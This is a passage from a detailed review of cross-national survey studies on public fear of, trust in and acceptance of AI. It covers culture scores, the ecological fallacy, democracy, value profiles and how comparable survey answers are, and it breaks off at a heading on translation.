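None of the 11 national characteristics that the researchers examined had a significant correlation with fear of AI in any of the six jobs. The characteristics were gross domestic product, the rule of law, religiosity, investment and progress in AI, how loosely a society enforces its norms, how easily people can form new relationships, and five of Hofstede's dimensions.

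This seriously weakens the idea that culture scores explain national attitudes, but doesn't refute it. The five dimensions did not include uncertainty avoidance, which researchers often expect to matter most for new technology. The study also covered only 20 countries, so a correlation had to reach about 0.44 in either direction to be significant at the 5 per cent level. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of this size would miss it about three times out of four.

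### The ecological fallacy

The trait-matching model seemed to predict fear far better than the culture scores did, but the size of its advantage depends on whether the analysis uses individuals or averages. Among individuals, each extra matching trait was associated with about 1 point less fear, and matches explained 0.4 per cent of the variance. When Dong and colleagues repeated the analysis with one average for each job in each country, matches explained 40 per cent.

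Most of the jump in explained variance from individuals to national averages comes from averaging. Suppose average fear is 58 in one country and 62 in another, and people's answers typically lie 30 points from their own country's average. Knowing which country people live in explains only about 0.4 per cent of the variance between individuals, because answers vary much more within each country than between the two averages, but it explains all of the variance between those averages. Individual differences cancel out when researchers average 500 answers, so a factor that has little effect on any one person's answer can account for most of the difference between countries.

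The 40 per cent of variance explained also partly reflects differences between jobs. People in nearly every country fear AI judges more than AI journalists, so any factor that separates those two jobs will predict a good share of the variation in average fear. When Dong and colleagues allowed for how much people generally fear AI in each job, the explained variance fell to 15 per cent. Their model also gave each country its own general level of fear, so it is better at explaining differences between jobs within a country than differences between countries, such as why Indians fear AI more than the Japanese do. In China, Japan and Turkey, people did not fear AI less in jobs with more matching traits.

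People's ratings of AI's potential did not by themselves predict fear, either for individuals or for national averages. In the studies of chatbot companionship, the belief that machines have human qualities accounted for part of the gap between East Asians and Americans. A similar belief helped predict fear of AI at work only when considered together with what people expected of the job.

The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of inferring how individuals differ from how group averages differ. In the study by Dong and colleagues, this mistake would only exaggerate a relationship that has the same direction at both levels, but in other cases the direction reverses. The 2021 American survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that individualists were more favourable to AI than other Americans. In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025)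 therefore expected people in individualist countries to be more favourable too, but found the opposite.

Both findings can be true. Individualist Americans may like technology more than other Americans do, while jobs, politics or news coverage may make Americans as a whole warier than Indonesians. Hofstede's measure of individualism also differs somewhat from the American scale, which focused on freedom from interference by society. A country's individualism score therefore doesn't reliably indicate what its individualists think of AI.

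### Studies that do find links with culture

Rauchfleisch and colleagues analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from its first two months, 30 November 2022 to 1 February 2023. They used a language model to classify each tweet as positive, neutral or negative, and identified many users' countries from their profiles. Overall, there were about 60 positive and 36 negative tweets for every 100 neutral ones. Based on the published coefficients, a country scoring 50 points higher on individualism than one with those figures would have about 52 positive and 49 negative tweets per 100 neutral ones. A country scoring 50 points higher on uncertainty avoidance would have about 54 positive tweets. Power distance made no significant difference.

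People who tweet about a new chatbot are an unusual group, and programmers wrote more of these tweets than any other occupation. Users in individualist countries joined the discussion earlier, but that can't explain why they were more critical, because early users were generally more positive. National income might explain it, because individualist countries tend to be rich and the analysis did not control for income.

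*Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?* (Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder, 2024) compares uncertainty avoidance scores for ten European countries with answers from 7,855 people in a November 2019 Eurobarometer survey. People in countries with higher uncertainty avoidance were more likely to worry that AI would leave them with nobody to complain to, or that it would be unclear who was responsible for an accident. They were no more likely to worry about discrimination.

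Uncertainty avoidance had no overall link with wanting government regulation of AI, although people who dislike uncertainty might be expected to want firm rules. It was linked to more support for leaving ethical issues to the industry. Wilczek and colleagues argue that uncertainty avoidance raises demand for government regulation indirectly, because people with the two worries were more likely to want it. If so, something else about these countries must cancel out the effect.

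The European results also rest on fewer comparisons than they seem to. To allow for differences in media systems, the researchers sorted the ten countries into five pairs, so they could estimate the effect of uncertainty avoidance only from differences within each pair. Ireland and the UK both score 35, and the scores are close in Denmark and Sweden (23 and 29) and in Germany and Austria (65 and 70). Italy (75) and France (86) differ more. Roughly two-thirds of the information comes from comparing the Czech Republic (74) with Poland (93), but Poland is also much more religious. The analysis treated the 7,855 people from only ten countries as separate pieces of evidence, so it probably overstated the certainty of the results.

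A third study linked power distance to trust. *A Machine Learning Model for Understanding Trust in AI* (2024), the summary of a research talk, describes a model that predicted countries' trust in AI from 554 values, based on answers from 153,828 people. Predicted and actual trust correlated at 0.88, and respect for authority was the best predictor. With 554 values and fewer than 200 countries, some values will predict trust well by chance. Four follow-up studies, some of them experiments, also linked power distance to greater trust, and they are better evidence than the model.

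Another line of research uses culture scores to predict how well prepared governments are to use AI. *The association between national culture and AI readiness* (Komatsu, Ždanovič and colleagues, 2026) compared Hofstede's scores for 61 countries with an index of 40 indicators covering government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. Readiness was higher in countries with more individualism (a correlation of 0.55) and long-term orientation (0.47), and lower in those with more power distance (−0.38) and uncertainty avoidance (−0.31). The index doesn't measure public attitudes, which may be hostile even where the government is well prepared. The US, for example, ranked first on the index but was one of the three most fearful countries in the survey by Dong and colleagues.

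| Study | What it measured | Higher individualism | Higher power distance | Higher uncertainty avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Fear of AI in six occupations | No significant link | No significant link | Not tested |
| Rauchfleisch and colleagues | Tweets about ChatGPT | Less favourable | No significant link | Fewer positive tweets |
| Wilczek and colleagues | Worries about AI and views on regulation | Not tested | Not tested | More worry about two of three risks |
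| *A Machine Learning Model for Understanding Trust in AI* | Trust in AI | Not reported | More trust | Not reported |
| Komatsu and colleagues | Government readiness for AI | More ready | Less ready | Less ready |

More individualist countries seem to have higher readiness but less favourable attitudes, while countries with greater power distance seem to show the reverse. Wealth could produce this pattern even if culture had no effect, since rich countries tend to have more individualism, less power distance, better-equipped governments and warier publics. Komatsu and colleagues did not control for national income.

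Uncertainty avoidance has the most consistent results of the three, as both studies of attitudes link it to some form of wariness. But among the teachers Viberg and colleagues surveyed, those more averse to uncertainty trusted AI more. Even if the European result is sound, it doesn't follow that people who are averse to uncertainty distrust AI.

Data from a single country can also support different conclusions, depending on the question. The talk described Japan and South Korea as the countries least open to AI, while the survey by Dong and colleagues found Japan among the least fearful. In online surveys from November 2024, *Beyond the machine* found average trust in AI of 3.41 out of 7 in Japan and 2.48 in the UK. Because Japan scores high on uncertainty avoidance, it strengthens the expected link in a study of openness and weakens it in a study of fear. Japan's individualism score also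 differs between studies, at 46 in Komatsu and colleagues and 62 in Rauchfleisch and colleagues, apparently because they used different versions of Hofstede's scores.

There is less evidence on Inglehart and Welzel's two axes. *Cultural currents* (Nadoleanu, Bran and Stăiculescu, 2023) compares them with Eurobarometer answers from EU countries and concludes that several cultural mechanisms influence attitudes to AI. That conclusion is too general to support the prediction that people worry more about losing control to AI where self-expression values are stronger.

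### Income, media and corruption

Many surveys find that people in richer countries are warier of AI. Morning Consult's *Gauging Global Consumers' Fear About Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that people in developed countries are generally more likely to call AI a threat. AEI's *WEIRD Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence and Its Regulation* describes a 2023 Ipsos survey of 31 countries that found much higher trust in emerging markets than in high-income countries. Jovančević and colleagues cite a study in which people from 48 countries imagined having an AI boss. Those from less developed countries were less negative about it.

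It is therefore surprising that Dong and colleagues found no correlation with income in their survey. One reason may be that they asked only about fear, and only about AI taking over human jobs. People can trust AI in general and still be afraid of an AI judge. Dong and colleagues also acknowledge that asking directly about fear may have made people feel more negative. India's high level of fear weakened any link with income, and its rank varies considerably between surveys.

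Income could affect attitudes without changing anyone's values. In a poor country with few doctors, a patient may compare an AI doctor with having no doctor. *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?* (Zhang, Jing and Gu, 2026) cites research in which people from more corrupt countries more strongly preferred algorithms to human decision-makers. A person who expects an official to ask for a bribe has a practical reason to prefer a machine, whatever the country's score for power distance.

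Media could also affect attitudes. Zhang and colleagues report that American films often show robots as dangerous, while East Asian stories more often make them helpers or heroes. The effect of media is hard to separate from that of culture, because film-makers share their audience's culture and try to please that audience. But if a new series of popular films changed attitudes within a few years, that would count against an explanation based on lasting values.

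### Democracy and acceptance of AI

Apart from culture, the best-developed explanation for national differences in attitudes toward AI is a country's political system. In *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) compared average attitudes in 47 countries with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which rates countries from 0 to 10 on matters such as elections and civil liberties. The attitudes came from online surveys of 48,340 adults, conducted from November 2024 to mid-January 2025. On average, people in more democratic countries were less accepting of AI (a correlation of −0.70), thought it less trustworthy and trusted it less.

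Kiss and Rosa-García then compared countries with similar incomes, ages, education and AI literacy. The link between democracy and acceptance shrank by about two-thirds but remained significant. A score five points higher on the democracy index went with about 0.2 points less acceptance and 0.3 points less perceived trustworthiness on the survey's rating scales. The link between democracy and trust was no longer significant. The results for acceptance and trustworthiness held without China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, the least democratic countries in the sample. They were similar with democracy scores from 2017, so the recent spread of AI can't have caused the pattern by weakening democracy.

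Richer countries also tend to be more democratic. Average acceptance was 0.51 points higher in emerging economies than in advanced ones, but the gap shrank to 0.34 points between countries with similar democracy scores. The link between democracy and acceptance nearly halved when the researchers accounted for whether an economy was emerging. Part of the gap between emerging and advanced economies may therefore be due to politics, and part of the link with democracy may be due to wealth.

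To test whether culture explained the result, Kiss and Rosa-García added an individualism score, which was available for 42 of the countries. People in more democratic countries were still less accepting of AI and thought it less trustworthy. When the analysis included only democracy and individualism, both had significant negative links with acceptance, perceived trustworthiness and trust, and individualism was the stronger predictor of the last two. When the researchers added AI literacy, the link between individualism and acceptance disappeared, and its links with trustworthiness and trust weakened and were no longer significant at the 5 per cent level.

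AI literacy also strongly predicted acceptance. It combined average knowledge of AI, people's confidence in using it, and the share who had received training. Adding it to the democracy score raised the explained variance in acceptance from 49 to 88 per cent. Exposure to AI may therefore explain much of the variation between countries, though people who like AI are also more likely to use it and seek training. If a country's culture or politics influences how much its people learn about AI, comparing only countries with similar literacy also removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

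Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who are used to unexplained decisions by their rulers may demand fewer explanations from AI, or that people who defer to authority may also defer to machines. The second explanation resembles the finding that respect for authority predicts trust in AI, so culture and political system may not be competing explanations. A simpler possibility is that governments that control the news can present AI favourably. Online panels in poorer countries may also reach more people who are comfortable with technology, which would exaggerate how enthusiastic people there are about AI.

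Inferring from these national averages that authoritarian people like AI would be another ecological fallacy. Among the Serbian participants in the study by Jovančević and colleagues, more authoritarian men were more negative about ChatGPT. A smaller European study by Pham and colleagues suggests that the result also depends on the question asked. According to Kiss and Rosa-García, it surveyed 4,004 people in eight countries and found more favourable attitudes to AI in flawed democracies than in full ones, but no difference in trust in AI solutions.

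The survey by Dong and colleagues found no link between fear of AI and the rule of law, which is also hard to reconcile with the 47-country result. Even with 20 countries, a correlation as strong as −0.70 would reach significance about 95 per cent of the time, so the small sample doesn't fully explain the discrepancy. The results may differ because the rule of law is not the same as democracy, or because fear of an AI judge is not the same as acceptance of AI in general. Researchers could find out which difference matters by asking both kinds of question in the same countries.

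### Few countries, many tests and similar neighbours

The fewer countries a study includes, the stronger a correlation must be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The figures below assume that each country is an independent case.

| Number of countries | Correlation needed for significance at the 5 per cent level |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.44 |
| 47 | 0.29 |
| 61 | 0.25 |

The small number of countries also limits how many rival explanations researchers can test at once. When Kiss and Rosa-García included individualism and all their other measures, they had 12 predictors for 42 countries. With so little data for each predictor, a few unusual countries can change the results, as the researchers warn.

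Running many tests creates the opposite risk of finding links that aren't there. Dong and colleagues calculated 66 correlations, one for each pairing of 11 national characteristics with six jobs. About three would be significant by chance if the tests were independent. They found no significant correlations, so this risk doesn't affect their result, but it does affect studies that report links. A common correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.8 per cent for the six dimensions that Komatsu and colleagues examined. Individualism, long-term orientation and power distance meet this threshold, but uncertainty avoidance, with a p-value of 1.5 per cent, does not.

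Neighbouring countries add less evidence than the same number of unrelated countries would. Denmark and Sweden have similar histories, languages, incomes and scores for uncertainty avoidance, so counting both partly counts the same case twice. If the ten countries in the European study amounted to only five independent cases, a correlation between their averages would have to reach 0.88 to be statistically significant. Five of the 20 countries in the study by Dong and colleagues (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) share a main language and much of their media.

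Comparing immigrants within the same country can avoid some of these problems. *Individualism-Collectivism and Risk Perception Around the World* used this approach to study everyday dangers. Among 150,000 people in 142 countries, those in more individualist countries thought these dangers were less likely, even after the researchers adjusted for personal experience. The pattern was similar but weaker when the researchers compared immigrants and their children by the culture their families came from.

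The study did not cover AI, but if people in individualist countries generally see less danger in daily life, the more critical view of ChatGPT in their tweets probably doesn't come from a general tendency to worry. The comparison of Canadian students of East Asian and European descent applied a similar idea to chatbots, but compared only two broad groups. To do the same for culture scores, researchers would need a large survey that included immigrants from many countries and recorded where people's parents were born.

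## Many-country surveys analysed person by person

A correlation between national averages leaves out the disagreement within each country. Researchers who analyse each respondent's answers and country together can estimate how much of the disagreement about AI is between countries, and whether a value predicts attitudes among people in the same country.

### Differences within and between countries

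Suppose four people in country A rate AI at 4, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10, and four people in country B rate it at 2, 4, 4 and 6. The overall average is 5, and the squared differences from it add up to 24. If everyone gave their own country's average instead (6 in A and 4 in B), the total would be 8. Differences between the countries therefore account for a third of the variance, and differences among people in the same country account for the rest.

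To study a value person by person, researchers often subtract the country's average score from each person's score. For egalitarianism, the result shows how much more or less egalitarian someone is than the average person in their country. National laws and policies can't explain a link between that result and views of AI, because people in the same country live under the same ones.

Individual answers can also show why two countries differ. Suppose that in both countries 60 per cent of people who are optimistic about science favour AI, compared with 40 per cent of everyone else. If 70 per cent of people in country A are optimists and 30 per cent in country B, support will be 54 per cent in A and 46 per cent in B. This 8-point gap is a composition effect, because it arises from A having more optimists. But the gap would also be 8 points if half of each population were optimists and only 44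 per cent of the optimists in B favoured AI, with the other rates unchanged. Optimism would then matter less in B. The national averages look much the same in both situations, but a government that wants more support would need quite different remedies.

A survey of 20 countries provides only 20 cases for testing whether wealth or individualism explains why countries differ, even when researchers analyse each respondent's answers individually.

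### Twenty economies before ChatGPT

Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies. Pew Research Center conducted the interviews from October 2019 to March 2020, before ChatGPT was released, and asked whether the development of AI had mostly been a good or a bad thing for society. Rice and Wu left out the 14 per cent who gave neither answer. Of the rest, 65 per cent chose "good", and the share ranged from 43 per cent in France to 85 per cent in India.

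Despite that 41-point range, the economy people lived in explained only 6.7 per cent of the variance in their answers. Most economies were much closer to the average than France and India, and all of them had many people on both sides. The ranking also did not divide simply into East and West. Sweden and Spain (both 74 per cent) were close to Japan (78 per cent), while Malaysia (54 per cent) was level with Germany and the UK.

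Rice and Wu then added sex, age, education, religiousness, trust in institutions, views of science and exposure to science news. Among the 22,397 people who answered every question used in the model, the full model explained 14 per cent of the variance by one formula and 19 per cent by another that better suits yes-or-no answers. The share attributed to differences between economies fell to 5 per cent, which suggests that those differences arise partly because the economies' populations differ in these characteristics. The adjustment may also remove some of an economy's own influence, because a country's government and media can affect how far people trust institutions.

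Views of science and trust in institutions were the best personal predictors of views of AI. People who thought science had mostly positive effects on society were about 22 percentage points more likely to call AI good than similar people who thought its effects were mostly negative. But views of science accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variance on their own, partly because few people held the most negative view. Men were 8 points more likely than women to call AI good.

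Kiss and Rosa-García used democracy, AI literacy and population characteristics to explain 85 to 92 per cent of the variance between national averages in acceptance of AI, its perceived trustworthiness and trust in it. But if countries account for about 7 per cent of the variance between people, explaining 90 per cent of the differences between countries explains only about 6 per cent of the differences between people. Their model may therefore be excellent at predicting which countries are more favourable to AI but explain very little about why people in the same country disagree.

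Rice and Wu also fitted a separate model in each economy. Positive views of AI were associated with positive views of science in 19 of the 20 economies and with trust in institutions in 17. Other links were less consistent. Better-educated people were clearly more favourable to AI in Australia but slightly less favourable in India, which is hard to reconcile with the deficit model. More religious people were less favourable in 11 economies, and there was no clear link in the other nine.

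The same questions also predicted opinion much better in some countries than in others. They explained the most variance in Australia (22 per cent), Canada, the UK and the US, and the least in India and Malaysia (6 to 7 per cent). Opinions about AI may have been more closely tied to views of science in the English-speaking countries, or the questions may have suited respondents there better.

These results provide little evidence about technical knowledge, although Rice and Wu include awareness and knowledge in their explanation. The survey measured how often people came across science news but did not test their knowledge of AI. It also had no general values questionnaire, so its closest measures of values, apart from views of science, are trust and religiousness.

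Wang's *Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in 20 Countries* (2025), another analysis of 20 countries, also shows that both personal and national factors matter for perceptions of AI, according to Flanders and Nungsari. The two kinds of factors need not matter equally, though, and in Rice and Wu's data the personal ones together explained more.

### Science optimism in 24 countries

Flanders and Nungsari drew on far more survey questions about values, and on much more recent answers. The World Values Survey asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity, and 33,803 of the 40,960 respondents chose one or the other. Of these, 57 per cent chose "good", after weighting to match each country's population.

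The researchers trained a computer model to predict these choices from the answers to 287 other questions, without including each respondent's country. They used 64 per cent of the respondents to train the model, 16 per cent to tune it and the remaining 20 per cent to test it.

They measured its accuracy with the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random person who called AI good than to a random person who called it bad. For example, if two people who called AI good get scores of 0.8 and 0.5, and two who called it bad get 0.6 and 0.3, the order is right in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.

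The full model had an AUC of .769. The most informative question was whether science and technology make the world better or worse. Removing it lowered the AUC to .747, which means the model put about 22 fewer of every 1,000 pairs in the right order, a loss of 8 per cent of its advantage over guessing. This fall measures only what the question adds to the others. People who are optimistic about science also tend to answer other questions in particular ways, so the remaining questions can partly make up for the missing one.

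Other answers associated with a favourable prediction included support for letting experts make decisions, a university education, email use and openness to immigration. Confidence in the government was sometimes associated with a less favourable prediction once the model adjusted for the other answers. Flanders and Nungsari warn against treating these as separate causes because the answers overlap so much.

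Science optimism was also the most consistent predictor across countries. When the researchers fitted separate models for each country, ten times each, it was among the ten best predictors in at least half of the runs in 20 of the 24 countries. Gender, the next most consistent, met this standard in five. The result agrees with Rice and Wu's, although the two surveys were about five years apart and covered mostly different countries.

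The World Values Survey does not settle whether values matter more than knowledge, because it did not test what people knew about AI, and education and email use are poor substitutes for such a test. It is also doubtful whether science optimism counts as a value.

### Eleven value profiles and no AI camps

Studies often use people's answers about AI to divide them into enthusiasts and sceptics, then describe how the groups differ. Groups formed this way are bound to disagree about AI. Flanders and Nungsari wanted to know whether grouping people by their broader values, without using their answers about AI, would produce a similar divide.

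The researchers grouped respondents by their answers to 243 questions about values and social position. They left out questions about AI, and they left out country, language and ethnicity so that the groups would not simply reproduce nationalities. A computer program placed people with similar answers close together and merged neighbours into larger groups. The researchers compared divisions into 10 to 15 groups and chose 11, mainly because those groups were the most distinct. They looked at what each group thought of AI only after they had settled on the groups.

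| Profile (descriptions simplified) | Share of sample | Called AI good |
|---|---|---|
| Secular, liberal about private life, less trusting of institutions | 9% | 62% |
| Religious and traditional, active in associations | 6% | 61% |
| Religious mainstream, fairly well connected | 13% | 61% |
| Religious, restrictive about private life, in favour of redistribution | 18% | 60% |
| Tolerant of some rule-breaking but in favour of force and order | 5% | 59% |
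| Active in civic life, trusting of institutions | 8% | 56% |
| Moderately secular and open | 9% | 55% |
| Highly secular, liberal and cosmopolitan | 10% | 54% |
| Disadvantaged, politically inactive, fairly keen on order | 8% | 53% |
| Closed to immigrants and other outsiders | 5% | 51% |
| Religious and traditional about family life, without being authoritarian | 9% | 49% |

Religious profiles appear both near the top and at the bottom of the order, and the two most secular profiles differ by 8 points. No profile is close to united in its view of AI. Being devout or liberal is therefore, on its own, a poor guide to what a person thinks of AI.

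Differences between the profiles account for 0.7 per cent of the variance in answers. The typical profile is only about 4 points from the overall average, while people within each profile are split almost evenly.

Values may explain more of opinion about AI than the 0.7 per cent that the profiles explain. The researchers designed the profiles to summarise 243 answers, most of which have little to do with technology, so the profiles can hide the effect of a value that matters. Two people in the same profile can still differ a lot in science optimism. The low figure is, however, evidence against the idea that whole worldviews line up for and against AI, as cultural theory would lead one to expect.

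This could change if parties take sides on AI, which they may not yet have done in many of the 24 countries. Flanders and Nungsari cite research suggesting that people's opinions become more consistent with each other when parties and other groups take sides.

The boundaries of the profiles are uncertain. When the researchers changed technical settings or took equal numbers of people from each country, many respondents were grouped with different people. Agreement with the original grouping was between 0.42 and 0.68, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The weak link between the profiles and views of AI was much more stable. When each country contributed equal numbers, the profiles accounted for 0.8 to 1.0 per cent of the variance.

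### The same value in different settings

Most of the disagreement is between people with the same profile, so Flanders and Nungsari looked for values that separate supporters from critics within each profile. Among highly secular cosmopolitans, people whose science optimism was one standard deviation higher (measured within countries) were 17 percentage points more likely to call AI good. The difference was 5 points among religious traditionalists who were active in associations, and two profiles showed no clear link.

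The researchers also sorted the 24 countries into three groups by each country's mix of profiles and average values, again leaving out answers about AI.

| Group of countries | Called AI good | Difference for one step of science optimism |
|---|---|---|
| Religious-traditional (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco) | 66% | No clear difference |
| Mixed (ten countries, including Colombia, Kenya, Malaysia and Pakistan) | 57% | +8 points |
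| Secular (ten countries, including Canada, Japan, Sweden and the US) | 61% | +14 points |

Of the three groups, the religious-traditional one was the least optimistic about science and the most favourable to AI. Within the secular countries, however, people who were more optimistic about science were clearly more favourable to AI. A researcher with only the three group averages might conclude that optimism about science makes people dislike AI. The earlier results on individualism showed the same kind of reversal.

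In another test, Flanders and Nungsari predicted answers in each of the 24 countries using a model trained on the other 23. The AUC averaged .654, but in the same four countries (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco) it was below .55, hardly better than guessing. The factors that lead people there to favour or reject AI seem to differ from those in the other 20 countries.

Flanders and Nungsari suggest that values may affect views of AI partly through what people think AI stands for, such as scientific progress, a stronger nation or rule by machines. In a country where people see AI mainly as a route to prosperity, someone could welcome it without caring much about science. The theory of multiple modernities would offer this explanation, but it remains a guess because the survey did not ask people what AI meant to them. People in these countries may also have understood the question about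 science differently.

The theory also makes the stronger prediction that the same value will go with favourable views of AI in one setting and unfavourable views in another, but the evidence for this is weak. More secular thinking went with favourable views among moderately secular, open people, and seemed to go with unfavourable views among people who trust institutions and are active in civic life. The unfavourable link was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The estimated link between science optimism and favourable views was slightly negative in the religious-traditional countries but could easily be zero, so the evidence supports a link that is strong in some places and absent in others.

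The high support in the religious-traditional group also depends on who had an opinion. About 18 per cent of that group had not heard of AI, compared with 6 per cent of the secular group (leaving aside those who answered "don't know" or gave no answer, who raise separate problems). If people who had not heard of AI are included, roughly 54 per cent of the religious-traditional group and 57 per cent of the secular group called it good. Excluding them is reasonable, but it leaves a more selected group in Indonesia or Egypt than in Sweden, and perhaps a more enthusiastic one.

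### How firm are these results?

Flanders and Nungsari used a provisional version of the data, available in April 2026. The 24 countries do not represent the world, and China, India and Germany are not among them. Four countries are very few for a conclusion about religious-traditional societies, particularly when all have Muslim majorities. Something these countries share other than traditional values could explain the result.

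The analysis was exploratory. The researchers tried several ways of grouping people before settling on one, and they used the same respondents to define the profiles and to test for differences between them. Both choices make it easier to find differences that would not appear in new data. Eight of the 11 values seemed to work differently in different profiles, but when the researchers repeated the test with three other groupings, only science optimism did so every time.

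For this reason, the result on science optimism deserves more confidence than the rest. It also held when the researchers kept only the 16 countries where interviews began in 2024, and when they dropped questions that too few people had answered in some countries. A liberal view of private life seemed to matter more for views of AI in the less secular countries, but that difference disappeared when the researchers kept only the 2024 countries.

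Relying on a single question about AI is a more serious limitation. Respondents had to choose between good and bad, so someone who values medical AI but fears job losses had to choose one or give no answer. The question was also about AI's effect on humanity, so the results may not apply to views on regulation or on handing decisions to AI.

### National culture and AI adoption

Studies of people's willingness to use AI also suggest that the setting matters. Researchers can pool the results of many such studies in a *meta-analysis* and check whether a link is stronger in some cultures than in others. In a made-up example, the correlation between finding a chatbot useful and intending to use it might be 0.6 in individualist countries and 0.4 in collectivist ones. National culture would then *moderate* the link, or change its strength.

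According to Flanders and Nungsari, the meta-analysis *The Moderating Effect of National Culture* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that national cultural dimensions moderate how several factors relate to people's attitudes towards adopting AI and their intentions to adopt it. This finding on adoption complements the World Values Survey result about AI's effect on humanity.

A narrower meta-analysis, *Unveiling the Drivers of ChatGPT Adoption*, combined 30 studies from 16 countries to examine, among other things, whether the links between people's views of ChatGPT and their adoption of it vary with culture. It was motivated by contradictions between earlier studies. For example, some found that people intend to use ChatGPT more if they find it easy to use, while at least one found no such effect. Culture could explain these contradictions, but so could differences in the studies' design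 and in whom they recruited.

Meta-analyses of this kind combine individual answers with a culture score for the whole country, without measuring whether the individualists in a study behave differently from its collectivists. With 16 countries, it is also hard to distinguish a moderating effect of individualism from one of national income, for the same reason as with correlations of country averages. A moderating effect in such a meta-analysis is therefore stronger evidence that links differ between countries than that culture explains the difference.

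### Trust in AI and in those who control it

*User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries* (Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues, 2026) reports an autumn 2024 survey of 11,259 people who already used AI. Average trust in AI ranged from 3.0 out of 7 in Ireland to 4.6 in Brazil. Differences between countries accounted for about 10 per cent of the variance in trust (calculated from the published averages), close to the 7 per cent in Rice and Wu's older survey.

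The researchers analysed each country separately to see whether the same things predicted trust in AI everywhere. In all 12 countries, people trusted AI more if new technology made them feel close to other people. They also trusted it more if they had positive attitudes to it, though this is almost true by definition. Confidence in learning to use AI predicted trust in nine countries. People who felt in control when using technology trusted AI more in Finland, Ireland and Poland, but less in South Africa.

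Bergdahl and colleagues, who studied the same psychological needs, had linked a feeling of control to favourable attitudes to AI in Finland and across six European countries. The newer results do not necessarily conflict with theirs, because Cvetkovic and colleagues compared people with equally positive attitudes to AI. If feeling in control makes people like AI, and liking it makes them trust it, that comparison would hide much of the effect of control on trust.

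Listing the countries where a predictor is statistically significant can also exaggerate how much countries differ. The coefficient for feeling in control was 0.11 in Poland, which was statistically significant, and 0.06 in Germany, which was not. With about 500 people in each country, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The difference between Ireland (0.24) and South Africa (−0.09) is much harder to attribute to chance. Cvetkovic and colleagues suggest that it may have to do with national values or how far each country has adopted AI, but caution against crediting a single factor.

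Public trust in AI regulation varies widely by regulator. Across the 25 countries surveyed by Pew Research Center (2025), a median of 53 per cent of adults trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the US and 27 per cent for China. Trust in the EU was only modestly higher in its member states (a median of 54 per cent) than elsewhere (48 per cent).

Views of foreign powers can also affect what people think AI should do. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 about six military uses of AI, ranging from advice on decisions that put nobody's life at risk to weapons that kill without human control. Such weapons were the least popular use in every country.

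People who saw more benefit in AI in general were more supportive of its military use, and this was the strongest predictor of support. Among people who saw the same benefits, those who were more hawkish, meaning readier to see military force as legitimate or necessary, were more supportive. Hawkishness is closer to a value than a belief in AI's benefits is. Surprisingly, people who saw more risk in AI were also more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues think some of them may regard military AI as dangerous but necessary.

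Other views mattered only in some places. Europeans who distrusted Russia tended to support military AI more, as did people in the UK and the US who trusted the United States. A European who distrusts Russia has an obvious reason to want stronger defences. Because the researchers asked each person about these powers, they had some evidence of what military AI meant to people in different countries. The World Values Survey had no such evidence for AI in general.

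## Whether answers from different countries and groups can be compared

India had the largest share of respondents calling AI good for society among the 20 economies that Rice and Wu studied, at 84.5 per cent. In the 20-country survey by Dong and colleagues, India was among the three countries where people most feared AI doing human jobs. Read separately, the two results give very different impressions of Indian opinion.

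### Why India looks both hopeful and afraid

The simplest explanation is that one survey asked about AI's effect on society and the other about AI in particular jobs, and people can welcome the first while fearing the second.

India's first place also depends on leaving out people who answered neither "good" nor "bad", as Rice and Wu did. Pew Research Center's *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence* includes them in its report on the same survey, conducted from October 2019 to March 2020, and India comes third.

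| | Called AI good, everyone counted | Called AI good, only "good" and "bad" counted |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 72% | 83% |
| South Korea | 69% | 78% |
| India | 67% | 85% |
| Taiwan | 66% | 80% |
| Japan | 65% | 78% |
| France | 37% | 43% |

According to Pew Research Center, 12 per cent of Indians called AI bad and about a fifth did not call it either good or bad. Excluding people who gave neither answer raises the share calling AI good by 18 percentage points in India but by only 6 in France.

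Another survey from about the same time suggests that wording matters even more. *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (Neudert, Knuutila and Howard, 2020) analysed the World Risk Poll, which asked respondents in 142 countries between May 2019 and January 2020 whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people over the next 20 years. In South Asia, 31 per cent chose "help" and 33 per cent "harm". India has roughly three-quarters of the region's population, so the share choosing "help" there could not have been much above 40 per cent, even if nobody in the neighbouring countries had chosen it.

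Among people who chose one of those two answers, the share choosing "help" was almost the same in South Asia (48 per cent) and North America (47 per cent). On the question Rice and Wu used, India was 28 points ahead of the US.

Dates and sampling are unlikely to explain this contrast, because the two surveys overlapped in time and both aimed to represent whole populations. The World Risk Poll asked about the future and described AI as machines or robots that can think and make decisions. That description is closer to an AI judge than the other question's "computer systems designed to imitate human behaviors" is. Indians may have liked the AI they had heard about so far but been much less sure about thinking machines.

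Dong and colleagues ran their survey later, which may have added to the fear they found, but nobody seems to have asked Indians the same question at both times. Their use of an online sample probably mattered less. Online samples tend to be better educated, and in Rice and Wu's data better-educated Indians were slightly less favourable to AI. But the published coefficient implies that if the sample had been one standard deviation better educated, the share calling AI good would have fallen only from 84.5 to about 82 per cent.

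### Translation

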